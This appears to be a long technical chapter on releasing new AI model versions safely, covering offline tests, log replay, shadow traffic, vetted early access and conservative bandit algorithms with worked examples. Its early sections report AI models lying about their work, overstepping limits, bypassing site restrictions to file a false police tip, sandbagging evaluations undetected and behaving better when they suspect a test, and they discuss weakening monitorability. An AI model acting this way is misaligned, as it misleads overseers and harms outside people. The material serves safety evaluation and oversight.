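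Offline testing works best against frequent faults that engineers already know to look for. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is a good example. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that internal testing revealed the model's dishonest reporting and overstepping. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it was dropping the release, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

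OpenAI therefore stopped before the model received any public traffic. A conservative bandit with no prior information about the model would have started by sending it about 5% of requests, or 50,000 tasks on the first day for a service that handles a million a day. OpenAI didn't need those tasks to learn what it already knew. Stopping probably also gave up some benefit, since OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. The size of that loss will stay unknown because nobody outside the company used the model. The loss counts as regret in a bandit model, but the conservative constraint never requires a company to try a new version.

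Testing an agent can itself harm outsiders, as the AISI runs did. AISI paused its highest-risk security evaluations after that incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says AISI has since tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. These changes make testing safer but less like real use. For example, if a model has no web access during tests, its testers will not find out whether it would submit a false tip to the police.

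### Replaying logged conversations

Replay tests the new version on users' past requests instead of invented ones, so the test includes the subjects, spelling mistakes and missing details found in real requests. The company takes these requests from logged conversations, with whatever consent and privacy protection its policies require. The logs contain ratings only for the old version's answers, so the new answers still need a grader.

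Replay also becomes less realistic after the first reply. Suppose a user mentioned her nut allergy and asked for a recipe, the old version suggested one with nuts, and she complained in her next message. If the new version suggests a recipe without nuts, her logged complaint no longer makes sense. Engineers can limit the test to first replies, keep the old version's earlier replies in place and test one new reply at a time, or use another model to simulate the user. Agents are even harder to replay because the new version may run a command that the old one never ran. The log doesn't contain the result of that command, so engineers need a way to simulate it.

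OpenAI used a method of this general kind for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior (actions contrary to what its developers or users intended) as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is useful because it covers many real tasks, but they came from inside an AI company rather than from the public. If a harm never appeared in 54,000 tasks, its rate could still be as high as one in 18,000 by the rule of three, or about 56 cases a day at a million tasks a day.

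Even this is optimistic if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then. Engineers can look for signs of this in the reasoning text a model writes while planning its actions, but such monitoring is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes this from tests of models before their release. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

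A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave the same way in real use, but the test alone cannot confirm this. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, although researchers had pushed it to evade their monitors in these trials. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model suspects a test in 95% of tasks and always behaves well when it does. Only 2,700 of 54,000 clean tasks would then be informative, and the rule of three would put the upper limit on the harm rate at one in 900 instead of one in 18,000. Replaying real tasks probably gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented scenarios do, but simulated tool results may add new ones.

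### Shadow traffic

Shadow traffic avoids some of this because the requests are current and arrive at their natural pace. It also tests whether the new version's servers can handle the load, which replay at a convenient hour does not. Since users never see the new version's answers, the company can shadow all of its traffic. At a billion requests a day, it would collect the three billion requests from the earlier calculation in three days, compared with 300 days for a 1% canary. However, it would need enough computing capacity for both versions to answer every request.

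The company then has to find the incidents. An automated grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would produce a million false alarms a day at that volume. For this reason, Anthropic searched its transcripts in two steps, first running a filter that needed little compute and then reading more carefully the 2% that the filter flagged. Each step can miss incidents, so the company has to divide the rule-of-three bound by the share of incidents that the whole search catches.

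Shadowing works poorly for agents. If the live agent books a flight and its shadow can do the same, the customer gets two tickets. The company must therefore block the shadow from sending, buying or deleting anything, which rules out most actions with irreversible effects. The run stops being realistic at the first blocked step. It is still useful for engineers to see that the new version attempted a purchase it should not have made, but they cannot see what it would have done next.

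### Release to vetted users

Letting selected people use the new version first fills part of that gap, because they can react to its answers and give it real work. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations in its Daybreak Access program and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests after determining that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

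The early access served partly to protect others. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first limited the model to businesses so that those businesses could address vulnerabilities, and compares this to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. A company can justify this head start even if it learns nothing from it. As a test, a few days of use by a few organizations would reveal obvious faults in professional work but very little about slow or rare harms.

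Vetted users are not a random sample of the public. They tend to be skilled, they know they have an early version, and they have agreed to report problems. Suppose a new version gives dangerous encouragement only to people in acute distress, in one of every thousand conversations with them, and those conversations are 1% of the total. The overall rate is then one in 100,000. If the vetted group consists of security engineers using the model at work, it could have a hundred million conversations without an incident. The rule of three would then put the rate below three in a hundred million. That bound is correct for the engineers, but the public's rate is more than 300 times higher.

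Early testers may not be using the same product as the public. Anthropic gives outside security testers and some early-access partners versions with reduced safeguards so that they can measure the model's capabilities and do defensive work. Their experience may therefore exaggerate some dangers of the public version. The company also learns little from it about how well the missing safeguards work or how often they would refuse a harmless request.

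### Using offline results to set the first stage

Besides approving or rejecting a new version, these screens can set how pessimistic the bandit is at the start. In the running example, where the baseline succeeds 80% of the time and the constraint requires 76%, a learner with no information about the new version starts by sending it 5% of traffic. If the new version has succeeded on 80% of 10,000 offline requests, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 1.4 points below that, at 78.6%. This is above 76%, so the learner could in principle send the new version every request immediately.

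That conclusion depends on live requests being like the offline ones. If the company thinks that live success could be lower by some number of points, it should subtract that allowance as well. When the lowest plausible rate L is below 76%, the largest starting share is 0.04/(0.80 − L):

| Allowance for the gap between test and live requests | Lowest plausible live success rate | Largest starting share |
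|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 100% |
| 5 points | 73.6% | 63% |
| 20 points | 58.6% | 19% |
| No offline data | 0% | 5% |

Offline data therefore justify a much faster start, at least for ordinary failures, even with a generous allowance for the gap between offline tests and live use. More test prompts would reduce the 1.4 points but not the allowance, which soon becomes the larger source of uncertainty. A company can set the allowance by comparing offline predictions with live results for past releases. If the gap never exceeded four points in ten releases, an allowance of five points would be reasonable, though not safe for a version that works in a new way.

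Test and live success rates can differ widely even when no one has made a mistake. Suppose the new version raises success on programming questions from 80% to 90% and lowers it on medical questions from 80% to 70%. On a test set that is 80% programming and 20% medical, it scores 86% and looks like a clear improvement. If live traffic is 30% programming and 70% medical, it scores 76%, the lowest rate the constraint permits. The company could correct the estimate by weighting the test results to match live traffic, if it knows the mix and has tested every important kind of request.

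A test's measure of success can also differ from what users need. Chishti and colleagues cite a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code. These would break a program that ran the output automatically, but someone copying code from a chat window would hardly notice them.

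To keep the statistics valid, Lonkar proposes that engineers must freeze the new version before drawing the test sample, and must draw a fresh sample if they change anything after seeing the results. Otherwise they may choose a variant that was just lucky on those prompts. Lonkar also wants the company to check the automated grader against a trusted reference separately for each new version, because a change in writing style can alter how often the two agree.

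This last check is sensible but needs many graded prompts. The difference between two versions' scores can be off by as much as two points in either direction on a scale where a success counts as one, so the simple interval is four times as wide as before. With 1,000 carefully graded prompts, it extends 17 percentage points either way, which is far too wide to confirm a drop of less than four points. Methods that use the fact that graders mostly agree would give a narrower interval. Lonkar has tried the framework only in a simulation, not on a working agent, and its guarantees hold only for the kinds of requests in the tests. A canary release afterwards limits how many people a mistaken comparison affects, but it does not make the comparison valid.

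### The dispute over learning from the public

Even after all these screens, some questions can be answered only by ordinary users. Supporters of gradual public release argue that a laboratory cannot foresee what hundreds of millions of people will ask, and that it is better to find out in small steps than all at once. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 gives them some support, since OpenAI's own tests let it through and users made its flattery obvious within days. Gradual release also gives outsiders time to prepare, as it did for the businesses that had early access to GPT-6 Astra. A company that switches everyone at once has not asked for anyone's agreement either, and it exposes more people while learning less from them.

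Critics object that the small stages are still experiments on people who did not agree to take part. Someone in the first 1% usually does not know it and could not easily refuse. That person bears the highest risk, while most of the benefit goes to later users and the company. A medical researcher who tested a treatment this way would normally need informed consent and ethics board approval. Agreeing to a website's terms of service is a poor substitute, particularly for a user who is young or unwell.

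Some of the people at risk are not users. The Philadelphia police had no dealings with Claude before it sent them a false tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their response that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". The incident happened during internal testing, but an agent in a 1% canary can reach the same websites, and asking its user for consent does not protect the people who run them.

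Asking for volunteers would answer much of the objection made on users' behalf, but it would bring back the problem with vetted users, because people who volunteer for an unfinished model differ from those who don't. A company could reduce this bias by inviting a random group and comparing those who accept with those who decline, but it would still learn least about people who never take part in tests.

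The case for learning from public use is strong for common, mild faults. A small stage reveals them quickly, each one does little damage, and most people already accept that their software changes without notice. The case is much weaker for rare, severe harms. A harm that occurs once in ten million requests will probably not appear in a canary release of a million requests, so the company exposes people to the risk and most likely learns nothing. If the harm does appear, someone has already suffered it. For these harms the company needs targeted tests and limits on what the model can do. If neither gives enough assurance, it has good reason to withhold the model, or at least the dangerous ability, from every user.

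## How Conservative UCB limits the new model's traffic

Once a new model has passed its screens, most of the remaining risk is ordinary failures such as wrong answers, clumsy summaries and code that does not run. A company can accept some of these failures for a while if the model may turn out to be better. Conservative UCB, the algorithm from Wu and colleagues, determines how much to accept, one request at a time.

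### The constraint and the budget

Let μ₀ be the baseline's mean reward, and let m(s) be the mean reward of whichever version served request s. The conservative constraint is that, after every request t,

m(1) + m(2) + … + m(t) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t

The budget is the left side minus the right. Each request to the baseline adds αμ₀ to it. Each request to a new model with mean μ₁ changes it by μ₁ − (1 − α)μ₀. With μ₀ = 0.80 and α = 0.05, requests to the new model shrink the budget only if μ₁ is below 0.76. A new model that succeeds 78% of the time is worse than the baseline, but each request to it still adds 0.02 to the budget.

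The constraint applies to mean success rates, not recorded successes, so good or bad luck doesn't affect whether it is met. For example, a good model can fail five times in a row without violating it. But nobody observes the means, so the company never knows its true budget, and the algorithm has to work from a low estimate.

### One request, step by step

The operator supplies μ₀, α and δ, the largest acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. With K new models under test, the algorithm then does the following for each request:

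1. It computes a confidence interval for each new model. After s rewards, the interval extends √(2 ln(Ks³/δ)/s) on either side of the average. The lower end, λ, never goes below 0. For the baseline, both ends equal μ₀.
2. It finds the version with the highest upper end, which is the one plain UCB would choose.
3. It computes the lowest plausible budget if that version served the request. Every baseline answer so far counts as μ₀. Every answer from a new model, including the one about to be served, counts as that model's current λ. From this total the algorithm subtracts the required minimum, (1 − α)μ₀t.
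4. If the result is zero or more, UCB's choice serves the request. Otherwise the baseline does.

The constraint holds after every request if every interval contains the true mean. In that case, λ is never higher than the new model's true mean, so the estimate in step 3 is never higher than the true budget. If the estimate is at least zero, the true budget will be too. If the estimate is negative, the baseline serves the request and adds αμ₀ to a budget that was not negative before. The intervals from step 1 are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they all contain the true means in every round.

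That argument doesn't depend on step 2. UCB helps find the better model quickly, but the guarantee would still hold if an engineer proposed versions by some other rule, such as a fixed schedule, and used the last two steps to decide whether to allow each proposal.

With δ = 0.01, there is up to a 1% chance that an interval fails to contain the true value, and in that case nothing limits the loss. A company may prefer a constraint on expected reward, which includes those cases. Wu and colleagues show that it can do this by setting δ to 1/n, where n is the horizon, and lowering α slightly. For a million requests, α falls from 0.05 to 0.049999.

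### How much traffic the new model can get

Suppose there is one new model, and let w be its share of all requests so far, including the one under consideration. The lowest plausible average reward is then (1 − w)μ₀ + wλ, and the constraint requires this to be at least (1 − α)μ₀. Rearranging gives

w ≤ αμ₀/(μ₀ − λ)

With no data, λ is 0 and the new model's largest allowed share of traffic is α, which is why the earlier examples started at 5%. With μ₀ = 0.80, the limit rises to 40% when λ reaches 0.70 and disappears when λ reaches 0.76.

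The formula limits the new model's share since launch, not its share on a particular day. Suppose a service sends the new model 5% of traffic for nine days, and λ then reaches 0.70. The model could take every request for the next five days before its overall share reached 40%. An engineer watching the traffic would see a jump from 5% to 100%. (Limits that apply to each request separately prevent this, at a price.)

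Counting unknown results pessimistically also helps when rewards arrive late. In the earlier example with a one-day delay, plain UCB lost 20,000 successes on the first day. Under the conservative constraint, λ stays at 0 until the first results arrive, so the new model gets at most 50,000 of that day's million requests and the service loses at most 1,000 successes.

### What the constraint costs

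This protection delays traffic to a new model even when the model is good. BudgetFirst, the simpler strategy mentioned earlier, puts the entire delay at the start, sending the new model no traffic until the budget could cover the worst total loss that ordinary UCB might later cause.

That worst loss grows roughly with √n. In the running example, each baseline request adds 0.04 to the budget, so BudgetFirst needs 25 of them to cover each success that UCB might lose. Its guarantee is therefore worse than UCB's by a factor of about 1/(αμ₀). BudgetFirst also needs to know the horizon in advance, and a company doesn't know the horizon if its next model has no release date.

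Conservative UCB waits only when its estimated budget runs out. Its regret is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L = 2 ln(Kn³/δ). The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the addition for the constraint. For one new model, a million rated requests and δ = 0.01, L is about 92. Ignoring constant factors, the first term is then about 9,600 successes and the second about 2,300. If the horizon were four times as long, BudgetFirst would have to wait about twice as long, while the second term would grow by only 9%.

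No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that for any method that satisfies the constraint, some set of success rates makes the expected regret at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(Kn/51.5). A learner must try a new model on the order of 1/Δ² times to notice that it beats the baseline by a small amount Δ. If the model is instead worse by Δ, those trials reduce the total expected reward by about 1/Δ. The constraint allows a total loss of only αμ₀n, so improvements smaller than about 1/(αμ₀n) can go unnoticed. Missing an improvement of that size for n requests adds about 1/(αμ₀) to the regret.

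In the running example, the part due to the constraint is about half a success and the other part is about 139, so at this scale the constraint adds little to the worst-case loss. Its part becomes the larger one only when α falls below about 0.02%. The proof uses the constraint only at the end of the horizon, so checking the total once a year instead of continuously would not improve the worst case.

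### The bound for one good model

The regret in a particular rollout can be far from what the order of a bound suggests. Suppose a new model succeeds on 84% of requests and the baseline on 80%, with α = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a million rated requests. Regret comes only from the requests that the baseline serves, at 0.04 each, so the total depends on how many it serves.

The general theorem limits baseline use to about 345,000 rated requests. If users rate one answer in 200, that is 69 million requests, or 69 days for a service that handles a million a day. By Vercel's six-week figure, the new model would be obsolete before the algorithm had to stop using the old one. Anyone who took this limit at face value would reject the method.

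But inequality (22), a step in the same proof, gives a limit of about 7,200, which is 48 times lower. The theorem uses a single formula for new models of every quality. A model worse than the baseline may use up the budget in proportion to 6L, so the theorem applies the constant 6 to all models. For this model the proof needs only 1/4, which accounts for a factor of 24. The theorem also divides by the new model's advantage over the baseline, 0.04, when it could divide by its advantage over the required minimum, 0.84 − 0.76 = 0.08, which accounts for the remaining factor of two.

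Even 7,200 is an overestimate, because the proof always uses the interval width for a million results, while the algorithm uses the width for the number of results it actually has. If the observed success rate stays at 84%, correcting this lowers baseline use to about 4,400. Wu and colleagues also make their intervals wide enough for rewards noisier than 0 or 1. For rewards of 0 or 1, an interval half as wide is enough, which lowers baseline use to about 910. At one rating per 200 answers, that is 182,000 requests, or under five hours of traffic.

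With the narrower interval, the rollout goes like this:

| Rated answers from the new model | Lower bound λ | Largest share since launch | Baseline requests needed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 5.6% | 170 |
| 100 | 53.7% | 15% | 560 |
| 580 | 69.7% | 39% | 910 |
| 1,000 | 72.7% | 55% | 810 |
| 2,000 | 75.7% | 94% | 140 |
| 2,160 | 76.0% | 100% | 0 |

The number in the last column stops growing after 580 answers from the new model. From then on, the algorithm sends every request to the new model, even though the data are still consistent with a success rate of 70%. This happens because step 3 values all the earlier answers at the current λ, so when λ rises, the algorithm also raises the value of the first hundred answers, which it once counted as nearly worthless. If the algorithm instead kept each answer at the value it had when served, the baseline would have to serve more than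 3,000 requests.

An engineer might reasonably object to sending all traffic to the new model on that evidence. The constraint permits this because it applies to the total reward since launch, and the 910 baseline requests have built up enough budget to cover the risk.

Now suppose the new model succeeds only 70% of the time. UCB stops using it after about 1,300 rated answers, when the upper end of its interval falls below 80%. (The 185 in the earlier example came from an interval that was valid for a single check.) By then the new model has produced about 130 fewer successes than the baseline would have, with or without the constraint. Plain UCB loses these successes over 1,300 consecutive requests, which is an eighth of the baseline's reward over that stretch. Conservative UCB spreads the same loss over about 6,500 requests, which reduces it to 2.5%. This is useful to a company worried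 about users leaving after a bad week.

### Where the extra caution comes from

In that last example, the loss was only half of the permitted 5% because the algorithm used a pessimistic estimate of the model's performance. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They gave the baseline a mean reward of 0.5, one new option a mean of 0.6 and three others a mean of 0.4, and averaged about 4,000 runs for each setting. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB had more regret than UCB at first but was nearly as good over long horizons. Unbalanced MOSS, which satisfies the constraint only at the end, had low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds.

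With these means, a learner that used all five options equally often would average 0.46, already above the required 0.45. The true constraint therefore hardly restricts exploration, and most of the extra regret must come from the algorithm not knowing that exploring is safe.

In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) gave one version of the algorithm the true means for its budget check, and that version's regret was almost the same as that of unconstrained UCB. They then looked for a better estimate that a learner could compute without knowing the true means. Conservative UCB subtracts a separate safety margin for each new option, while their method adds up all the rewards received from the new options and subtracts one margin from the total. The guarantee is still about means, but good and bad luck on different options can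 now cancel out.

In a simulation with ten options, α = 0.05 and a million rounds, the better estimate alone cut regret by 43%. With a second change, when UCB's first choice is too risky, the algorithm tries the most promising option that passes the check and uses the baseline only if none does. This change alone cut regret by 12%, and the two together cut it by more than 51%. This simulation used the least favorable of the 70 problems generated.

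A staged rollout would probably see much less of this benefit. With nine new options used equally often, the nine separate margins add up to three times the single margin on the total, but with one new model there is only one margin. The second change also helps only when there are at least two new options. A laboratory choosing among several candidate versions should use the improved algorithm, but one with a single candidate gains more from an interval suited to its reward, as the drop from 4,400 to 910 shows.

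Garcelon and colleagues also relax the constraint so that it applies only at checkpoints, such as every few days. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the extra regret in their bound disappears. They work mainly in the linear setting from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), where the expected reward depends on features of each request.

### When the baseline's mean is unknown

If the company has to estimate μ₀, the third step of the algorithm uses the upper end of the baseline's interval in place of μ₀. This barely changes the regret bound.

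Bounding the two means separately can still make the learner much too cautious if the estimates share errors. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, gives the extreme case of a new option that is identical to the baseline. Suppose the data put both means between 0.70 and 0.80. With α = 0.05, the learner compares the new option's lower bound, 0.70, with 95% of the baseline's upper bound, which is 0.76, and rejects the new option. But identical options have the same mean, so the new one can't fall below 95% of the baseline. The learner should bound the difference between the two directly.

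Cheng tested this in 200-round simulations where rewards depended on five features. The learner began with 20 past observations. When these covered many kinds of options, bounding the difference directly reduced baseline use from 88.2% of rounds to 19.4%. Recalculating the value of past choices as data came in, much as Conservative UCB does, reduced it further to 0.5%.

When the past observations covered only the baseline, as they usually do before a release, the direct comparison lowered baseline use only slightly, from 94.1% with separate bounds to 91.8%. Recalculation lowered it to 12.1%. These gains depend on the options sharing features, so that data about one option inform estimates of another. If a company records only two separate success rates, there is much less shared error to remove.

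### Rewards without a fixed mean

Everything so far assumes that each version's mean reward stays the same, which is at best an approximation. Wu and colleagues also analyze the adversarial case, in which the new model's rewards can follow any sequence, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm.

Past averages then don't help predict the next reward, so the learner can rely only on reward it has already received. It tries the new option only if its total reward would stay above the required minimum even if the next reward were zero. The budget grows in proportion to time, by αμ₀ per baseline request, while the loss it may have to cover grows with the square root of time. The budget is therefore certain to be large enough only after a number of rounds proportional to 1/(αμ₀)². In the running example, that factor is 625, compared with a corresponding factor of 25 for fixed means.

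The extra regret is of order KL²/(αμ₀)². If we count both versions as options, the explicit bound is about 48 million, which is too large to be informative for a rollout with a million rated requests. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or a better proof could lower the bound. Ordinary drift is much milder than the changes an opponent would make, and a control group on the old version handles a good part of it with less regret.

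### Limits on actual successes

The same worst-case check works when mean rewards are fixed. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, use it to guarantee the reward a company actually receives with certainty, not just with high probability. They do this because some organizations, such as a start-up with debts, can't accept any chance of falling short. The check works with any standard bandit algorithm, and the regret it adds does not grow with the horizon.

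With the 84% model, the baseline serves only about 40 requests on average, compared with 910 under Conservative UCB. As in the earlier example with an empty budget, the learner starts with 19 baseline requests, which build enough budget to cover one failure. Each success from the new model then adds 0.24. This check needs far fewer baseline requests because it requires no evidence about the new model's quality, only enough accumulated successes to absorb the next failure. If the model succeeds just 70% of the time, it gets 40% of traffic until UCB stops choosing it, and the company loses the full 5% it permitted.

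However, the certainty depends on a baseline with a known, constant reward, like interest on a bank deposit. An AI model's reward varies because each answer either succeeds or fails. If the old version fails on the first request, which happens 20% of the time, the total reward is 0 when the required minimum is 0.76. Du and colleagues can also handle a baseline whose reward varies within a known range above zero, but not a range that starts at 0. A company could credit each old answer with its average of 0.80, but then the guarantee would cover chance variation only in the new model's results.

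### Limits based on preferences

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) adapts the constraint to side-by-side comparisons. It scores each option by its probability of beating the best one available. If users prefer the new model's answer to the old one's 60% of the time, the new model scores 0.5 (an even match against itself) and the old one scores 0.4. The total score of the better options in the displayed pairs must stay above a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's total.

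Deb and colleagues show that a company can't reuse the older budget check unchanged. Comparisons reveal how far apart two options are but not how good either is, so a lower bound on total quality may stay loose however many comparisons users make. The learner can then keep falling back on the baseline forever. If it falls back by showing the user two answers from the baseline, it also learns nothing, because the user's choice between them is random. Deb and colleagues' algorithms bound the differences between options and, when the budget is short, show the baseline's answer beside one worth learning about.

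This constraint is too easy to satisfy in a rollout with one new model. A company could show the old and new answers together for every request without breaking the rule, because the page would always include the baseline. The score counts only the better answer, even though the user still has to read a bad one and may pick it because it is flattering.

### A fixed total instead of a percentage

A percentage limit allows more lost successes as requests accumulate. In the running example, it allows 40,000 per million requests for as long as the test lasts. A company that regards the rollout as a single experiment may prefer a fixed limit on the total number of lost successes.

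Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, study a limit of this kind, motivated by live A/B tests. The total shortfall of recorded rewards from the baseline's known mean may never exceed a cap, and rewards above that mean reduce the total. Their algorithm searches for the best of several candidates by testing all of them, dropping the worse half and repeating. It allots more of the permitted shortfall to the early rounds, when poor candidates are still in the test and the average shortfall per trial is larger. In their experiments, it matched or beat methods that divided the permitted shortfall evenly.

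The cap applies to recorded rewards, so the new model can reach it through bad luck. Suppose the cap is a shortfall of 100 successes, and the new model and the baseline both succeed on 80% of requests. Over 62,500 requests, the shortfall still has about a 32% chance of reaching 100 at some point and ending the test.

Limiting the shortfall in means avoids that problem but can let the new model take every request from launch. Cheng's version of the constraint includes a reserve, a fixed number of successes that the learner may lose in addition to the permitted percentage. With a reserve of 100 and a percentage close to zero, this happens because even 125 failures in a row would lose only 100 successes. With the intervals used in the table, a model that succeeds 84% of the time never exhausts the reserve, while one that succeeds 78% of the time exhausts it after about 640 answers, when it has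 actually lost about 13 successes.

A model at 81% also stops getting traffic, after about 950 answers. It is better than the baseline, but the difference is too small to detect before the model's worst plausible loss reaches 100. Baseline requests no longer add to the budget, so the model never gets traffic again. With α = 0.05 and no reserve, it would get all the traffic once the baseline had served about 1,700 requests.

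*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when the baseline never uses the new option. In the paper's example, both options succeed about half the time. If an algorithm guarantees an expected loss of at most 100 successes relative to the old option over a billion requests, then for some slightly better new option it misses out on at least 30,000 successes.

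The conflict eases if the baseline itself sometimes uses the new option. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a learner can then keep its expected loss against the baseline to at most 1, whatever the rewards, while its regret against the best option grows only with about √n, where n is the number of requests. That method requires knowing n in advance. Hu and colleagues' algorithm does not, but its loss against the baseline can grow with the logarithm of n. The algorithm mixes a learner's choices with the baseline's, starting with equal weight on each. It doubles the learner's weight when the baseline is clearly falling behind the best option, and restarts more cautiously when the learner's regret gets too large.

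For a rollout, the baseline would have to be something like 99% old version and 1% new. Hu and colleagues' bound then limits the expected loss to 62 successes over a million requests. This is far below the 40,000 that α = 0.05 permits, but it limits only the average loss, so an unlucky rollout can lose more. The bound also leaves out the loss from the 1% itself. If the new model succeeds 70% of the time, that share alone loses 1,000 successes compared with using only the old version.

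The other half of the guarantee, that the learner will find the better model, provides no assurance at this scale. Even if the unspecified constant in the bound is 1, the permitted regret over a million requests is in the hundreds of millions. A company could rely on this algorithm to limit its average loss, but it would need other evidence that a good model would ever get most of the traffic.

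## Learning which requests the new model can be trusted with

A new model can be better on average and still be much worse for some of the people who use it. Suppose a service handles three kinds of requests, with these success rates:

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60% | 80% | 86% |
| Coding | 30% | 80% | 84% |
| Medical questions | 10% | 80% | 60% |
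| All requests | 100% | 80% | 82.8% |

Conservative UCB uses only the overall success rate, so it would eventually send every request to the new model. At a million requests a day, users overall would get 28,000 more successful answers, but people with medical questions would get 20,000 fewer. If the service kept medical questions on the old model and sent everything else to the new one, overall success would be 84.8%, and no kind of request would have a lower success rate than before.

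To find such a split, the learner has to look at the request before it picks a model. Bandit researchers call the information it uses the "context", which can include the request's subject, length or language.

### Who bears the loss

The conservative constraint doesn't protect medical users here, because it applies to total reward. With α at 0.05, it allows overall success to fall to 76%. The new model could fail every medical question and still meet the constraint, with 76.8% success across all requests.

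A better cover letter would hardly make up for a wrong dose, even for someone who uses the service for all three purposes, and someone who only asks medical questions would get nothing in return.

The obvious remedy is to give each kind of request its own constraint and budget, but this takes longer. The table below assumes a million requests a day, one rating per 200 answers, observed success rates equal to the true ones, and the narrower intervals that suit rewards of 0 or 1. It counts rated answers from both models.

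| Constraint applies to | Result | Rated answers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests together | New model takes all traffic | 2,000 | 9 hours |
| Writing | New model takes over | 1,050 | 8 hours |
| Coding | New model takes over | 1,500 | 1 day |
| Medical questions | Learner drops the new model | 2,700 | 5 days |

During those five days, the new model serves at most a tenth of medical questions, so medical success stays at about 78% or higher.

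A learner that tells the three kinds apart but has only the total constraint would stop using the new model for medical questions sooner, because gains on writing could offset losses on medical questions. Each writing request that the new model serves adds 0.10 to the budget, and each medical one subtracts 0.16. Once writing had built up enough budget, the new model could take every medical question for about 13 hours, until the learner had the 270 ratings it needs to reject the model. Both constraints lead to about 10,800 extra failures, but the total constraint exposes everyone who asks a medical question during those 13 hours, while the separate one exposes one in ten over five days.

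Either way, 54,000 people get a medical answer from the worse model so that 270 of them will rate it. Doctors could have graded 270 test answers before launch and found the same 20-point gap.

Separate constraints can also hurt small groups that would gain from the new model. Suppose 1% of requests are in Welsh, and the new model raises success on them from 80% to 84%. The learner needs the same 1,500 rated answers as it does for coding, but collecting them takes 30 days instead of one. If the model stays in service for six weeks, Welsh speakers get its full benefit for only 12 days. Separate constraints also protect only the groups the company thought to name, so if the new model is worse for people who write in broken English and nobody made them a group, their loss is again hidden in the average.

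### Describing requests with features

The three-way split treats coding and medical questions as having nothing in common. Linear contextual bandits let the learner use similarities. They describe each possible choice, meaning a request paired with a model, by a list of d numbers called features. The expected reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

The learner knows the features φ but has to estimate the weights θ, which are the same for every request. In the example, the new model could have three features, each equal to 1 for one kind of request and 0 for the others. The weights are then its three success rates, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.60, and an answer to a coding question doesn't improve the estimate for medical questions. If a feature can be 1 for any kind of request, such as "contains a number", each answer also improves the estimates for other kinds.

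Conservative Linear UCB, the algorithm in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, handles each request as follows:

1. It estimates the weights from the ratings so far by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights. Around the estimate it draws a confidence set, which has the shape of an ellipsoid.
2. It looks for the model that could earn the most on this request under any weights inside the ellipsoid. This is the optimistic choice.
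3. It runs the budget check on that choice, using whichever weights in the ellipsoid are worst for all of its optimistic choices so far, including this one.
4. If the check passes, the optimistic choice serves the request. If not, the baseline does.

The ellipsoid is short in directions where the learner has a lot of data and long where it has little. If the new model has 6,000 rated answers on writing and 1,000 on medical questions, the ellipsoid is about 2.4 times (the square root of six) as long in the medical direction as in the writing direction. As in the version without features, the guarantee fails with probability at most δ. The check must use the same set of weights for all past choices, so it is less pessimistic than one that assumes the worst about each request separately.

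The baseline can be a policy as well as a single model. A company that already sends coding requests to one model and writing requests to another can use that arrangement as its baseline. The algorithm needs the baseline's expected reward on each request as an input, although a variant estimates it instead.

### What the caution costs

The regret splits into two parts. On requests that the optimistic choice serves, the learner loses no more than ordinary linear UCB would, which is of order d√T over T requests, ignoring logarithms. On requests that the baseline serves, it loses the gap between the baseline and the best available model. The paper proves that the number of baseline requests has a limit independent of T, whereas the limit Wu and colleagues proved for the version without features grows slowly with T.

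In the running example, that limit still comes to hundreds of millions of rated requests, even with three features, so the formula is useful for seeing how the limit grows but not for planning a rollout. The limit grows with d², so ten times as many features makes it at least a hundred times larger. It also grows with 1/(αμ₀)² when the baseline is already the best choice for some requests, as it is for medical questions here.

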